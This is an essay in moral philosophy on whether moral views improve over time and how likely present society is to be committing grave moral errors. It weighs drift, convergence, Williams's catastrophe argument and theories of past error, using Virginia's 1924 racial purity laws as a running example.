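Perhaps past and present judgements do contradict each other, but values change at random and every age approves of its own. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives a simple model of this view, in which a culture has twenty-six values, each between −1 and +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, while another puts it at −0.3 and thinks people should favour their own race. Even if these numbers change at random, each society will think less of values that differ from its own.

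Random changes alone could make the illusion convincing. Suppose each value takes an independent random step every decade, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The distance between two periods is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each value. Ignoring the limits at −1 and +1, the sum of squares after *n* decades averages 26 × 0.05² × *n*, or 0.065*n*, so the typical distance is about 0.8 after one century and 1.6 after four. People looking back over four centuries would see values move fairly steadily towards their own, although no step had a preferred direction.

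The essay *Value evolution* goes further and denies that there could be any evidence of moral improvement. It challenges readers to describe a whole society that judges older values better than its own but keeps its own for a century. A society that thought the older values better would already have adopted them. This is a good reason to ignore a society's approval of its own values as evidence of improvement, but it doesn't rule out other evidence, such as the discovery that a value rested on false beliefs about health.

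Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, answers the charge of circularity by distinguishing progress from whatever happens next. By progress he means only changes that his readers would endorse, and he expects most of them to endorse the growing acceptance of homosexuality. This definition is clear, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because Plecker and Powell endorsed the Racial Integrity Act just as sincerely. Karnofsky accepts that he has nothing to offer readers who are unmoved by his examples.

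Drift predicts that condemnation should run both ways. In the calculation, we are as far from the people of 1924 as they are from us, so we should appal them as much as they appal us. A commenter on *Value evolution* doubts this, arguing that someone sent back to Rome would be horrified by slavery and gladiators, whereas a Roman brought here would mostly wonder how we manage without them. Another commenter replies that a visitor from the past might well be disgusted to see other races marrying into his family. Both are probably right about some cases. People may have accepted cruel punishments as a necessary evil, and would be glad to learn they could do without them. But Plecker thought interracial marriage was awful in itself, and modern Virginia would have horrified him.

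Schwitzgebel proposes a more systematic test. If societies are slowly finding moral truths, societies far from certain values should move closer to them, and societies that reach those values should tend to stay. If values are only drifting, no value should be hard to leave and trends should soon reverse. A commenter notes that a random walk with momentum could look like progress for a long time, which is why Schwitzgebel prefers comparing cultures to studying the history of a single one. He admits that a proper survey of many cultures over centuries would be difficult.

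The argument from past error depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are, and values merely drift, our values are no likelier to be true than those of 1924, and we should trust them very little. If there are no moral truths, nobody has made a mistake of this kind, so there are no past errors to generalise from.

### Huemer's argument from convergence

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, thinks moral history looks very unlike drift. By "liberal" he means an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects each person's dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He says attitudes have become more liberal on war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Slavery is now illegal everywhere. These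 changes fit a coherent outlook, have continued for centuries and have reached nearly every society.

If each of the nine attitudes were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, there would be a 1 in 512 chance of all nine becoming more liberal. Huemer explains the shift by moral realism. He argues that liberal values are objectively correct and that people have some ability to recognise this by thinking, as they do with mathematics.

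He describes how this could happen without anyone being especially wise. Most people absorb the values of their culture, but a few are slightly less biased and notice some of its errors. They rarely get far ahead of their neighbours. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. The reformers tend to argue better and hold more influential positions than their opponents, so society shifts a little, and the next generation starts from there.

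Huemer also answers the worry that we would have accepted slavery if we had grown up among slaveholders. Most of us believe that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts say so, and in most past societies trusting the experts would have given us a false belief about its age. We still know the Earth's age, because our experts reached it by a reliable method. He thinks our culture also came to oppose slavery through a reliable process, though not a scientific one.

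If Huemer is right, the argument from past error no longer undermines itself. He claims only that present morality is reliably better than what came before, not that it is complete or wholly correct. That is enough for us to call the valuing of racial purity a mistake while doubting many current moral beliefs.

### Social causes of the liberal trend

In *Contra Huemer On Morals*, Alexander replies with a dialogue. One speaker points out that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties, yet nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct. In her view, countries copied ties from one another, as they copied parliaments and bills of rights. She adds that someone in 1750, after three centuries of European conquest, could have concluded that history was moving towards colonialism.

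A Virginian in 1924 could have made a similar argument by pointing to the state's tightening racial laws and the growing support for eugenics. Huemer could fairly answer that this trend was shorter and narrower than the one he cites. But the example shows how easily people mistake a trend in their own period for the direction of history.

Hopster disputes the assumption that the nine attitudes changed independently. Campaigns for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and one country's revolution inspired the next. Members of the United Nations negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 after a war that many countries had shared. If all nine attitudes had moved together, the chance of a liberal result would have been one in two rather than one in 512. The true chance is presumably somewhere between, but the coincidence is much smaller than Huemer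 suggests.

This doesn't explain why the attitudes moved towards liberalism rather than away from it. Huemer argues in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* that conformity can explain why a person holds a belief, but not why a whole society's attitudes shift in a particular direction. Hopster agrees that mutual influence doesn't explain the direction, and looks for other causes.

One candidate is wealth. The economist Robin Hanson reports in *Testing Moral Progress* that richer nations hold more of the values Huemer describes, and that nations acquire them as they grow richer. Huemer objects that rich and secure aristocrats were usually the oppressors. But Hanson points out that a pattern between societies need not hold within them. For instance, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even where rich people have about as many as their poorer neighbours. The APA post reports that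 material security, education and access to information together predict support for personal freedom and equality better than a country's religion or location. This only partly supports Hanson, because education might also help people reason well about morality, as Huemer would expect.

Hanson has a cleverer but less persuasive objection. He argues that rational learning should not produce a steady, predictable trend, because a rational person who expected to hold more liberal views next year would adopt them now. But Huemer describes biased people who can see only a little further than their neighbours, and they could easily produce such a trend.

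Slavery is a good test, because critics had made the case against it long before abolition. Hopster asks why, if people were recognising a moral truth, they recognised it when they did. He cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. This is compatible with the evidence that abolition was expensive for Britain, because an alternative can cost more and still make it possible to imagine doing without slaves.

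Alexander's sceptical speaker makes a related point about temptation. She argues that northerners found it easier to oppose slavery because cotton could be grown in the American South but not in the North. Similarly, she expects people to start respecting animal rights once someone invents a good meat substitute. Her opponent replies that this makes liberal values sound like real morality and the older ones like excuses. She resists, since many modern values also depend on modern conditions, but finally allows that concern for others may be the value that wins when nothing else gets in the way. This concession falls far short of proving moral realism, but it also describes something very different from drift.

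*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) gives the fullest account of the direction of moral change. Most people dislike being beaten, robbed and ordered about, so they demand better treatment whenever they have the power to get it. As societies become less violent, people also find it easier to feel for one another. Cofnas argues that hunter-gatherers had overthrown domineering leaders and lived as rough equals, at least among men, before farming brought back hierarchy. If so, the modern trend is partly a return to that earlier equality, not a steady advance over millennia. In his view, self-interest and empathy don't track objective moral truth, so convergence by itself doesn't support moral realism or its rivals.

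This account explains the breadth of the trend well, because slaves, women and colonised peoples all had reasons to resist. But it gives us less reason to distrust liberal judgements than Cofnas suggests. People who resist mistreatment usually know a lot about what it does to them, and a society that has to listen to them will learn about harms it had ignored. Whether those harms matter morally is a further judgement, which people like Plecker got wrong.

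Even if social forces shape moral beliefs, the old judgements may still have been mistakes. In *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, Leffler (2023) argues that moral progress itself shows how far social and psychological forces shape moral beliefs. He thinks this counts against Huemer's kind of realism, in which people intuit moral facts that have no effects. It does not count against views that tie moral truth more closely to human attitudes, or that allow moral facts such as the injustice of slavery to have effects. Sauer also accepts that morality has improved but denies that realism explains the improvement. Someone can therefore reject Huemer's explanation and still hold that Virginia was wrong about racial purity.

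## How likely is it that we are making mistakes of the same kind?

If the people who valued racial purity were mistaken, as nearly everyone now thinks, it doesn't follow that we are making mistakes of the same kind. Williams gives two reasons to think we are. One is an induction from history, and the other is a calculation based on how many ways there are to go badly wrong.

### Williams's induction from history

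Williams argues that we are probably committing a moral catastrophe, which he defines as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of the society share responsibility. If the wrongdoing harms people, the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to an insult. A single wrongful execution doesn't count because it is too small in scale. Responsibility for American slavery, for example, extended to people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

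1. A society can commit a moral catastrophe without knowing it.
2. Nearly every past society did.
3. We are in much the same position to judge our own morality as those societies were to judge theirs.
4. So we are probably committing one too.

The first premise assumes moral realism, and Williams says he is writing mainly for fellow realists. A reader in an online discussion of Williams objects that people may condemn us in a hundred years, but "there's no one true reference frame". Williams rejects the view that innocent mistakes are always excused. He imagines a Nazi who sincerely believed, because of his skewed experience of life, that he was improving the human condition. This man might deserve less punishment, but Williams thinks his life was still a moral disaster.

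To support the second premise, Williams challenges readers to name one society, other than our own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, start unnecessary wars or routinely allow torture. He doubts that there is one. His condition about scale shrinks the sample, because most societies were too small to wrong millions of people. But the empires and nations large enough to qualify are the societies most like ours, so the smaller sample probably helps his case.

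Williams illustrates the third premise with Rome. The Romans knew they had made moral progress since abolishing human sacrifice, but not how much more they still had to make, and Williams thinks we are in the same position. His parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He calls it naive, "even un-Copernican", to assume that we happen to live at the moment when people finally got morality right.

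Danaher (2019) defends the same premise in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* by pointing to everyday moral doubts, such as whether to eat meat or give more to charity. These doubts show that our moral knowledge is incomplete. But a society could have many such gaps without committing a catastrophe, so the premise also requires that we are no better than our ancestors at noticing the worst errors.

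### Fifteen chances to be wrong

Williams's second argument, which he calls disjunctive, doesn't depend on history. He asks readers to imagine that society has become exactly as they think it should be. He thinks it would probably still be committing a moral catastrophe, because there are so many possible ones.

Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, the slaughter is as bad as killing a million people. If fetuses have a full right to life, abortion is a wrong on the same scale. If they have no moral standing, then each year about a million American women who become pregnant by accident may be upending their lives because their culture wrongly taught them that they should. There may also be errors that nobody has considered. To use Williams's example, if each human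 brain contained a second consciousness that the dominant one ordered about, there would be 300 million slaves in America.

Suppose we are 95% confident, for each of fifteen practices, that it is not catastrophic. Suppose also that the fifteen judgements are independent, so being wrong about one doesn't change the chance of being wrong about the others. The chance that all fifteen are right is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%. We should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that at least one practice is catastrophic, even though we are confident about each of them.

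The result depends on how confident we are in each practice and on how we count practices. With 98% confidence in each, the chance that all fifteen are sound rises to 74%. With thirty practices at 95%, the chance would be only 21%, but someone could get from fifteen to thirty just by dividing each practice in two, and this shouldn't make anyone less confident in the whole. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer and some of the risks are well above 5%.

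Moral judgements are also rarely independent. If we are wrong to discount the interests of animals, we are probably also wrong about meat, fur and animal experiments. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions when each judgement still has a 5% chance of error.

| How the fifteen judgements are related | Chance that all are sound | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
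| Independent | 46% | 54% |
| Seven pairs of opposite errors that exclude each other, plus one other judgement | 45% | 55% |
| A 20% chance of a shared defect that makes each judgement 25% likely to be wrong | 80% | 20% |
| All stand or fall together | 95% | 5% |
| Every error excludes all the others | 25% | 75% |

Williams points out that many possible errors exclude each other. For instance, we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He takes this as another reason to think his figures are conservative, but exclusion within pairs hardly changes the result. A shared defect changes it much more, and the history of prejudice suggests that such defects are common.

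The expected number of errors is 0.75 in every row. If the judgements are either all correct or all mistaken, there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all are. Shared defects therefore make a catastrophe less likely, but much worse if it happens.

Doubts about moral realism also lower the figure. Someone who gives realism a 50% chance of being true, and whose 5% estimates assume that it is true, should halve the 54% to 27%, which is still a high risk of something comparable to slavery.

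### Beckstead's case against moral intuition

Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), treats moral intuitions as measurements that contain errors. He compares two compasses. One wobbles equally to either side of north, so averaging enough readings gives north. The other wobbles around a direction set by a single reading from the first, so averaging its readings never corrects the error in that original reading. If our moral intuitions are like the second compass, we won't find our mistakes by thinking up more examples of the same kind.

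Beckstead has three sorts of evidence that our moral intuitions are unreliable. One is the historical record, which he uses much as Williams does. He adds that past errors about women, slaves, prisoners, immigrants and other marginalised groups followed a pattern and did not cancel out. This strengthens the case for distrusting intuition but weakens Williams's calculation, which assumes that errors are independent. Beckstead considers the reply that morality is only what people would prefer under ideal conditions, in which case our ancestors may have made fewer errors by their own standards. He answers that they plainly made serious moral errors, and that a theory is less plausible if it can't account for this.

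Beckstead's second sort of evidence comes from psychology. When people are asked about only one of the two programmes, they will pay almost as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000. In another study, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000, apparently because the proportion was larger. The order in which philosophers read moral cases also affects their judgements. Beckstead expects researchers to find many more moral biases, because the lack of agreed standards of moral error makes them harder to detect than mistakes about money or facts.

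People are also overconfident. In one experiment, participants gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions, but the true answer was outside the range about 46% of the time. Estimating quantities is unusually difficult, so moral confidence may not be this inflated. But if it is inflated at all, the 95% in Williams's calculation is too high.

The third sort of evidence is that some firm moral convictions contradict one another. Beckstead illustrates this with a puzzle of a kind devised by the philosopher Larry Temkin. Two people receive painful but non-fatal electric shocks for nine years. It would seem worse if twice as many people received the shocks for 90% as long. After 199 such steps, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ people each receive a shock lasting about a fifth of a second. If every step made things worse, the last case would be worse than the first, yet most people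 think the first is far worse. They must give up that judgement, their judgement about at least one step, or the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

*Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory* uses puzzles like this one to defend the view that no moral judgements are true. This view goes well beyond what the puzzle shows, because giving up just one of the three convictions removes the contradiction.

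Only the historical part of Beckstead's case is evidence of people mistaking something worthless for a good. The psychological evidence and the puzzle show people failing to weigh things properly. Participants in the kidney stone study knew that kidney stones are bad, and everyone in the debate about shocks agrees that pain is bad.

### The same argument about science

Philosophers of science have debated a similar argument for much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes Leo Tolstoy, who predicted in 1893 that later generations would see some of the science of his day as his own generation saw medieval scholasticism. He wrote that denying this would mean treating his century as an exception, "a supposition we have no right to make". Williams's remark about Copernicus makes the same point.

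The modern version of this argument, called the pessimistic induction, is that if most successful theories of the past were false, current ones probably are too. It is usually attributed to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1981 listed false theories that had long been successful, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. He guessed that there were six of these for every successful theory whose basic entities we still believe in.

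The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections that also bear on Williams. One is that nobody knows how to count theories, or where the ratio of six to one came from. Societies and moral practices are just as hard to count. The other is that the induction leaves out the evidence for current theories. Modern medicine has far better support than the theory of the four humours ever had. Similarly, the Romans' error about slavery doesn't weaken our reasons for opposing it.

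However, successful predictions give us reason to trust scientific theories, and moral judgements have no obvious equivalent. White Virginians in 1924 had only their own conviction and their neighbours' agreement to support their judgements. It is less surprising that such weakly supported judgements turned out to be wrong, but some of ours may be no better supported.

Many philosophers answer the pessimistic induction by arguing that the parts of old theories that explained their success tended to survive. For example, physicists gave up the ether that light supposedly travelled through but kept the equations for how light reflects. The moral cases look similar, since people gave up duelling but kept the wish for respect. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that we use current theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it work, so the two are bound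 to match. His objection applies even more strongly to ethics, where we call respect the real good behind duelling partly because we still value it. A historian can reduce this problem by finding out what duellists thought they were fighting for, but still has to decide whether it was worth having.

### Had anyone thought of the better view?

Kyle Stanford summarises his own pessimistic argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, only for later scientists to think of a very different one that the old evidence supported equally well. He infers that current theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has thought of yet. If moral error worked the same way, our values might be wrong in ways that nobody could now point out.

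Frost-Arnold, in *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist*, replies that scientists had often heard of the better theory and rejected it. Ptolemy, for example, considered whether the Earth moves. If it did, the stars should have appeared to shift over the year, but nobody saw them shift until 1838, so the evidence he had was misleading. Frost-Arnold also argues that the physicists of 1800 would have rejected quantum mechanics if someone had presented it to them, because they had observed nothing that required it. A lack of imagination was therefore not their main problem. He adds that racist or sexist bias may lead scientists to reject a better theory even when the evidence favours it.

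In most of the moral cases, including duelling and American slavery, defenders of the practice had heard the better view. Even in ancient Greece, Aristotle reported that some people thought slavery unjust because it rested on force, and he argued against them. Misleading evidence sometimes contributed, as when people took the effects of discrimination as proof of inferiority. Bias seems to have mattered more, because those who rejected criticism of a practice usually benefited from it.

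People often failed to conceive of a practical alternative, such as an economy that worked without slaves. Not everyone who suffered from a practice saw it as wrong, either. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), argues that past wrongs were often not obvious "even to the victims". Foot-binding is a plausible example, since many women whose mothers had bound their feet still believed that it led to better marriages.

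If this pattern holds, someone has probably already objected to our worst practice, and most of us have dismissed the objection. That is more hopeful than Kyle Stanford's picture, although most dismissed objections really are bad, so the right one is hard to find. The pattern may also be partly an illusion, because we know which view won and can search the past for people who held it early. We can't do the same for errors that nobody has conceived of yet, since they leave no record to search.

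Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance of a scientific theory having a rival nobody has thought of depends partly on how old the theory is and how the scientific community works. In ethics, a judgement's age alone is weak evidence that it is right, since people accepted slavery for thousands of years. A judgement deserves more confidence if it has lasted among people who were free to attack it and had reasons to.

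### What does the sample leave out?

Williams could be right that nearly every society committed a catastrophe even if nearly every moral judgement those societies made was sound, because a society counts as a failure in the induction if it made even one catastrophic mistake. Suppose each society makes 200 important moral judgements, and each judgement has an independent 99% chance of being right. About 87% of societies will still get at least one wrong.

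Many moral judgements have lasted. Nearly every society has expected parents to care for their children and neighbours to be honest with one another. A list of past moral horrors leaves such judgements out, so anyone who uses it to estimate how often moral judgements fail will get far too high a figure. However, many societies that valued children applied that judgement narrowly and left unwanted infants to die.

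The sample is also biased the other way, because it omits any error we share with the past. The Romans ate meat and most of us do too, so we usually regard Roman meat-eating as normal. If it is wrong, it belongs in the sample, and the true rate of error is higher than the sample indicates. Nobody can correct for this without already knowing which shared judgements are wrong.

Past societies were not independent cases either, since they conquered, traded with and learned from one another. We can estimate how much this could matter with a standard formula called the rule of succession. If something happened in all of *n* independent cases, and we had no prior knowledge of its rate, the chance of it happening in the next case is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If twenty out of twenty independent societies failed, the chance that the next one fails would be 95%. If those societies belonged to only three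 independent traditions, it would be 80%. Williams's conclusion still holds, though with less certainty.

### Does correcting errors lower the rate?

If there were a fixed stock of possible moral errors, each correction would leave fewer for the next generation. The induction would then overstate our risk, because we have already given up slavery and racial segregation. The philosopher Michael Smith, quoted in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, is optimistic for a related reason. He notes that moral argument has tended to resolve disagreements that once seemed hopeless, and expects this to continue. But Williams can accept that our errors will eventually come to light and still think that we are making them now.

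The stock of moral errors may not be fixed, however. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable* discusses a Vox feature in which fifteen experts predicted what people would find unthinkable in fifty years. All but one expected history to move towards their own views. The exception was the political theorist Jacob Levy, who asked how many old moral errors keep coming back and how many new ones appear. He argued that the Holocaust was something new, not just a larger pogrom, because new technology and organisation had made new evils possible. The post adds that communist and fascist governments used slave labour on an enormous scale soon after most of the world had abolished slavery.

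Moral progress is compatible with a permanent risk of catastrophe if new errors keep appearing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation corrects a quarter of the grave errors it inherits and adds one new one. A society that starts with twelve will have ten after one generation and 8.5 after two, and the number will approach four but never fall below it. Every generation could truthfully say that it had improved on its parents while still committing several grave wrongs. To get the risk close to zero, a society would have to make fewer new errors as well as correct old ones.

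### Which judgements should we doubt?

Williams's argument leaves this open. MacAskill's essay series calls the present a moral catastrophe, but this is a different claim, because its examples include poverty, conflict and inequality, which most people already think are bad. Williams asks readers to set aside the catastrophes they know about, so agreeing with MacAskill is not in itself a reason to agree with Williams.

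Beckstead advises people to be especially suspicious of intuitions that conflict with their other firm convictions, and of intuitions that fit a known bias, even when they feel sure that the bias isn't affecting them. Most of the past errors he lists concerned people or animals with little power to object, which suggests that our judgements about such groups are more likely to be wrong than our judgements about honesty between friends.

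A narrow induction about misidentified goods is much weaker, because it rests only on racial purity and probably foot-binding. Two good examples show that this kind of mistake can happen, but they are too few to estimate how often it does. So although it is quite likely that we are doing grave wrong to someone, it is much less certain that we are devoting ourselves to something worthless.

Danaher accepts both of Williams's arguments but thinks they lead to a dilemma. If moral uncertainty is as widespread as Williams suggests, it would paralyse us, because any response could be catastrophic. Trying to learn more about morality might spread a persuasive error, and making society easier to reform might help the next fanatical revolutionary. If instead some moral judgements are secure enough to guide us, we will cling to them "like life rafts" and use them to limit any reform. Danaher's own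 candidate for such a judgement is that reducing suffering matters more than increasing pleasure. He expects this approach to be much more conservative than the one Williams has in mind.

Williams had already conceded part of this, since he accepts that measures to speed up moral progress may later need reversing. But the calculation suggests a better reply to the charge of paralysis, because it starts from 95% confidence in each practice, which is plenty to act on. An author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake, a puzzle that philosophers call the preface paradox. The author can keep writing, but should be willing to print corrections.

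Danaher's other point is harder to answer, because people do need some fixed judgements to tell a correction from a new mistake. White Virginians would have counted the value of racial purity among theirs.

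## Are we better placed than the people who were wrong?

Anyone who claims to know better than the white Virginians of 1924 should be able to explain why they went wrong and we did not. Smyth (2017), in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, calls such an explanation a theory of error. He argues that when many people have disagreed, nobody can claim moral knowledge without one.

He illustrates the idea with a child who thinks a stick is bent. An adult who replies that it is straight has pointed out the error but not explained it. A theory of error adds that the stick is standing in water, that sticks in water look bent, and that the child hasn't seen enough of them to allow for this. These facts don't prove that the stick is straight, but they explain why the child's opinion is less trustworthy than the adult's.

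The number of people who disagree also matters. Smyth imagines that Suzy sees a stick in an aquarium, believes it is bent, and trusts this belief because her eyesight is good. If 1,000 people with normal eyesight agree with her and one doesn't, she can ignore the exception, since even good eyes sometimes fail. If she then meets 10,000 people with normal eyesight who think the stick is straight, she can no longer rely on her eyesight to settle the question, because theirs is just as good. She needs some further fact that makes her belief more likely to be true than theirs. Mathematicians don't need such a fact, because whole societies have seldom been wrong about arithmetic, but we need one to trust our moral judgement over that of whole societies that accepted slavery.

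Smyth sets two tests for a theory of error, which explains why past societies made moral mistakes. The theory fails on symmetry if the cause it gives for our ancestors' mistakes affects us just as much. It fails on empirical adequacy if it identifies a difference between us and them but explains only a few of their mistakes. Relativists who deny that past societies were wrong don't need a theory of error.

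Suzy could also take the stick out of the water and run her hand along it. She would then know its shape even if she never learned why so many people had been wrong about it. But it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in ethics, since most ways of checking a moral judgement involve other moral judgements. So we need a theory of error more in ethics than we do for sticks.

### False beliefs about the facts

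The most popular explanation of past moral errors is that people had the wrong facts. Rosalind Hursthouse attributes much racism and sexism to false beliefs about people's intellectual capacities. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, quotes Ralph Wedgwood's similar explanation of Aristotle's defence of slavery. Aristotle thought non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that they were better off as slaves, and anyone with a modern education can find out that this is false. If Wedgwood is right, we are better placed than Aristotle because we have better evidence.

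But many beliefs that look factual are really moral. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted "whether a Jew can be really human". He was urging Jews to believe the truth, so he can't have thought they lacked the power to reason. He doubted their humanity because they denied that Jesus was the Son of God, and they did deny it. He used "human" as a term of moral approval. So if we say he despised Jews because he thought they weren't human, we are explaining one moral belief with another.

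Smyth also distinguishes rationalising a belief from explaining it. Suppose someone says that cockroaches are awful and we ought to exterminate them and, when asked why, answers that cockroaches spread disease. This answer is a rationalisation, because it would support the conclusion if we ought to exterminate whatever spreads disease. It explains the belief only if it is the reason the person holds it. Most people who hate cockroaches are disgusted by them, and would still hate them if they turned out to be clean. Similarly, supporters of the death penalty often say that it deters murderers, but Smyth expects most of them would still support it if they learned that it deters nobody.

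Smyth bases a rough estimate on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people often keep a moral judgement after someone has refuted their reasons for it. If 75% of moral beliefs come from gut feeling and the rest from factual beliefs, then when two people disagree there is a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) that both are relying on gut feeling and only a 6% chance that both are relying on factual beliefs. In the remaining 38%, correcting factual mistakes may or may not help.

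The 75% is an assumption, and the multiplication treats the two people's beliefs as independent. People arguing about the same question probably think about it in similar ways. If they always did, both would be relying on facts 25% of the time, which is four times as often but still a minority of cases.

Hursthouse's best reply is that false beliefs can spread and sustain an error even if they didn't start it. Haidt studied how individuals defend judgements they already hold, but a society also contains people with no strong feelings on a question, who accept what doctors and teachers tell them, and children who haven't yet formed a view. A child who grows up after psychiatrists have stopped calling homosexuality an illness has one less reason to condemn it. Factual error probably explains more about why moral errors last than Smyth allows, but less about why anyone was first attracted to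 them.

### Self-interest, class and religion

The philosopher Richard Boyd thinks class interests distorted moral thinking. Medieval doctrines such as the divine right of kings brought little benefit to most people but a lot to the elites who promoted them. David Brink adds individual self-interest and organised religion as causes of distortion. Smyth accepts that all three had enormous influence, so the theory fits the evidence.

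He thinks it fails because the influences blamed for past moral errors also shaped modern moral beliefs. The modern belief in equality grew out of the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God. The political theorist Judith Shklar described liberalism as the response of the lower and middle classes to the threat of authoritarian terror. If religion and class interest distort moral judgement, they may have distorted ours, and neither Boyd nor Brink offers evidence that these influences weakened during the Enlightenment.

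Boyd and Brink also face a problem that arises from their own view that moral beliefs are true when they match the norms that best promote human welfare. Scholars commonly say that religion and social hierarchy are nearly universal because they hold societies together and so benefit their members. If so, then on Boyd and Brink's view, religion and hierarchy should have led people towards moral truth. Boyd and Brink could reply that stable societies aren't necessarily happy. Virginia's racial order was stable for a very long time, though many people living under it were miserable.

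The charge of symmetry is also weaker than it looks, because the same motive can improve one person's judgement and distort another's. Self-interest gives a slave every reason to notice what slavery does to people, but gives his owner reasons not to. We can also look for beliefs that go against their holders' interests. A white American who opposes racial discrimination is giving up an advantage, so self-interest is a less likely explanation of this belief than of Plecker's. This evidence was stronger in 1924, when such a person would also have lost friends, than it is today, when the same opinion makes someone respectable.

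### Bad reasoning

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar suggest that moral views improve through consistency reasoning, as when a dog owner condemns dog fighting and so comes to doubt that factory-farmed meat is acceptable. If this also explains past moral errors, it implies that people in the past were worse than we are at seeing what their own values required.

Smyth replies that people can also become consistent by deciding that the difference between two cases matters. Someone who would save a child drowning nearby but does nothing for a child starving far away (the philosopher Peter Singer's example) could conclude that distance matters morally. Many past societies thought it important whether someone came from "around here", and acted on it. Smyth sees no reason to think they were less consistent than we are, and finds it extraordinary to suppose that slave-owners secretly held humanist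 values for ten thousand years. Buchanan and Powell give an example of a society keeping a good principle but narrowing its scope. A manual for schoolteachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

Campbell and Kumar could answer that people who redraw the boundary usually do so inconsistently. Virginia's Pocahontas exception was inconsistent, but Powell and Plecker wanted to narrow it, so consistency made their position harsher. Consistency is a good test of whether people are applying their values honestly, but not of whether those values are worth having.

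Intuitionists think that basic moral truths are self-evident, meaning that anyone who fully understands them is justified in believing them. One candidate is the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that everyone's welfare is equally valuable, which most past societies rejected. An intuitionist can't blame bad logic or a lack of evidence, because knowing a self-evident truth is supposed to require neither. The only remaining explanation is that these societies didn't understand the principle, and Smyth finds it hard to believe that ancient and medieval people couldn't understand such a simple sentence.

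The intuitionist W. D. Ross said that earlier generations lacked "moral maturity". Unless he could define maturity without mentioning correct moral beliefs, this only restates that they were wrong. Another possible explanation is that few people in unequal societies ever thought carefully about equality. But few people today think carefully about inequality, because they take equality for granted, so this explanation doesn't show that we are better placed than they were.

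An intuitionist might do better to say that understanding comes in degrees. A Roman senator could understand the words "a slave's welfare matters as much as yours" without any vivid idea of what a slave's life was like. This is plausible, but it means that people have to learn about other people's lives, often from those people themselves, before they can see the self-evident truth by thinking about it.

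### Who takes part in the argument?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks we can compare ourselves with the past without first assuming that our values are right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. A change that came from learning or discovery is more likely to be an improvement. She says we can learn by reducing bias and by trying out new ways of living.

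In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson argues that powerful people write moral rules in their own favour and rarely notice, because the people who suffer can't answer back. Even opponents of slavery did this. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but his plan for abolition would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades, because he worried about economic collapse and the fortunes of slave-owners. Anderson sees a bias in this, since he would not have accepted the same delay for white women.

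American slave-owners such as Calhoun claimed that slaves were better off than poor workers elsewhere. White abolitionists could argue with them about this indefinitely. Anderson points to better evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. Slaves also broke tools and left plantations without permission. She thinks moral rules must be ones everyone could accept, so she counts each act of resistance as evidence against slavery. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams likewise treats social movements, from abolitionism to #MeToo, as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action.

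The learning continued after abolition. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour. The freed people disputed its terms, and their disputes shaped others' understanding of freedom.

This theory of error handles symmetry better than the others because it identifies a difference that historians can check: whether the people harmed by a practice could speak, vote and organise. Anderson compares including them to running a blinded drug trial. A good procedure doesn't guarantee a true result, but its results deserve more confidence than those of a bad procedure.

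Anderson is less convincing when she treats mass protest as strong evidence in itself. In the 1950s, white Virginians organised in large numbers against integrated schools. By the same reasoning, their protests would suggest that integration was not something everyone could accept. She could reply that segregationists had dominated the debate for generations, so their protests gave nobody new information, whereas those of Black southerners did. That is a good reply, but it makes protest valuable for what it reveals rather than for how many people join it. She also relies heavily on slavery, where the victims could resist. People have passed laws to protect infants and animals, even though neither can organise a movement.

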